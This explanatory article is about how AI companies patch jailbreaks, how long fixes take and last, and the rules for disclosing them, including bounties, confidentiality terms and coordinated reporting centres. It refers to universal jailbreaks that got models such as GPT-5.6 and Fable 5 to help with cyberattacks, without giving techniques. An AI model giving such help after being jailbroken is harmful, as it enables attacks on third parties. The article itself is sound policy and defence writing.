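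A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can still patch that service. The patch protects the service's customers and stops attackers who use the service, but it doesn't affect private copies of the model. The remaining defences against those copies are outside the model, such as government help for organisations whose software a jailbroken model could attack. CNAS recommends this kind of response for any jailbreak that lets many more people carry out cyberattacks.

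Export controls have the same limit. Moussouris points out that the US can't use them to reach foreign and open-weight models, and she expects many of these to match Fable 5's abilities within months.

### How long fixes take and how long they last

No one seems to regularly publish figures on how long AI companies take to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish these figures for each model, along with the number and severity of reported jailbreaks.

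In the Fable 5 case, users regained access 19 days after the government's order, so the new classifier took at most that long, not counting any work Anthropic did before the order. The 19 days also included negotiations and testing with the government, and Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready. The biology update took "several weeks" of work and came 59 days after Fable 5's release, but it was meant to block fewer harmless requests, not to stop an attack.

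These are poor guides to the usual speed, because Anthropic had strong reasons to hurry: its newest product was offline and the industry was watching. Anthropic has since set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but it has not promised a deadline for finishing a fix.

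There is even less evidence on how long fixes last, and much of it is discouraging. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. A researcher retested a Claude jailbreak that Anthropic had marked as "resolved" and found that it still worked. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the newer model did better only in biology. xAI may have fixed that area but not the others, though the comparison doesn't show what caused the change.

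These cases don't establish how long a fix typically lasts. Measuring that would require running the original attack and reworded versions of it at regular intervals, and recording when one worked again.

### Who may publish a jailbreak?

A researcher with a serious jailbreak can post it publicly, report it privately or submit it to a paid programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Posting a jailbreak like that would warn users and put pressure on the company, but criminals could copy it before the company had a fix.

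Reporting privately avoids this danger but depends on the company's response. It can also be legally risky, because looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use. Protections for security researchers may not apply, since companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer these protections. The company may also have a reason to stay silent, as legal scholars have warned that a record of known risks could help people who sue a developer for negligence.

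Paid programmes offer money and an official channel, but researchers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons bars participants from discussing the jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are resolved. OpenAI's agreement also covers all findings. Moussouris, who helped establish disclosure rules for software, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company about its flaws. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't clear whether the finder may warn the others.

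Keeping a jailbreak confidential is reasonable while it still works, but much harder to justify once the company has fixed the problem, because silence then mostly protects the company's reputation. The company also decides how severe the finding was, often by unpublished criteria, and has an incentive to rate it low.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 has different terms. Poireault reported its launch on the day Fable 5 returned. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so the most skilled attackers may prefer a bounty or a private buyer. Because Anthropic's programme for weapons jailbreaks remains closed, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that it opened this one in response to political pressure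 over Fable 5.

Most proposals for reform borrow from software security. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It tells the affected companies, helps coordinate a fix and publishes the details afterwards. Researchers traditionally agreed to wait a few months before publishing, which gave the company time to act but didn't let it suppress the finding forever.

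In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for a similar centre for AI, a standard report form, and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. They argued that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends AI reports into the CERT centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can choose whether to cooperate.

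Developers also share jailbreaks among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement under which its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and ways to improve their safeguards. This could spread a fix faster than separate reports to each company would. But the exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often companies use it or whether it leads to fixes.

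Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do all of this for AI. It would accept reports throughout the year, rate them consistently, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and let the finder publish after a limited period of silence. They would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret and let researchers describe their work only in general terms. Both have an interest in easier reporting, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models. But when they complain about confidentiality, they quote the companies' own terms, which anyone can check.

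The software approach of staying silent until a fix is ready works less well for open-weight models, because private copies will stay vulnerable for as long as anyone keeps them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore recommends considering whether anyone can patch a weakness before deciding what to publish. It suggests that public reports can include overall results, the versions tested, broad classes of attack and examples with the dangerous parts removed. Publishers should also ask whether a detail only documents a weakness or makes it much easier to exploit.
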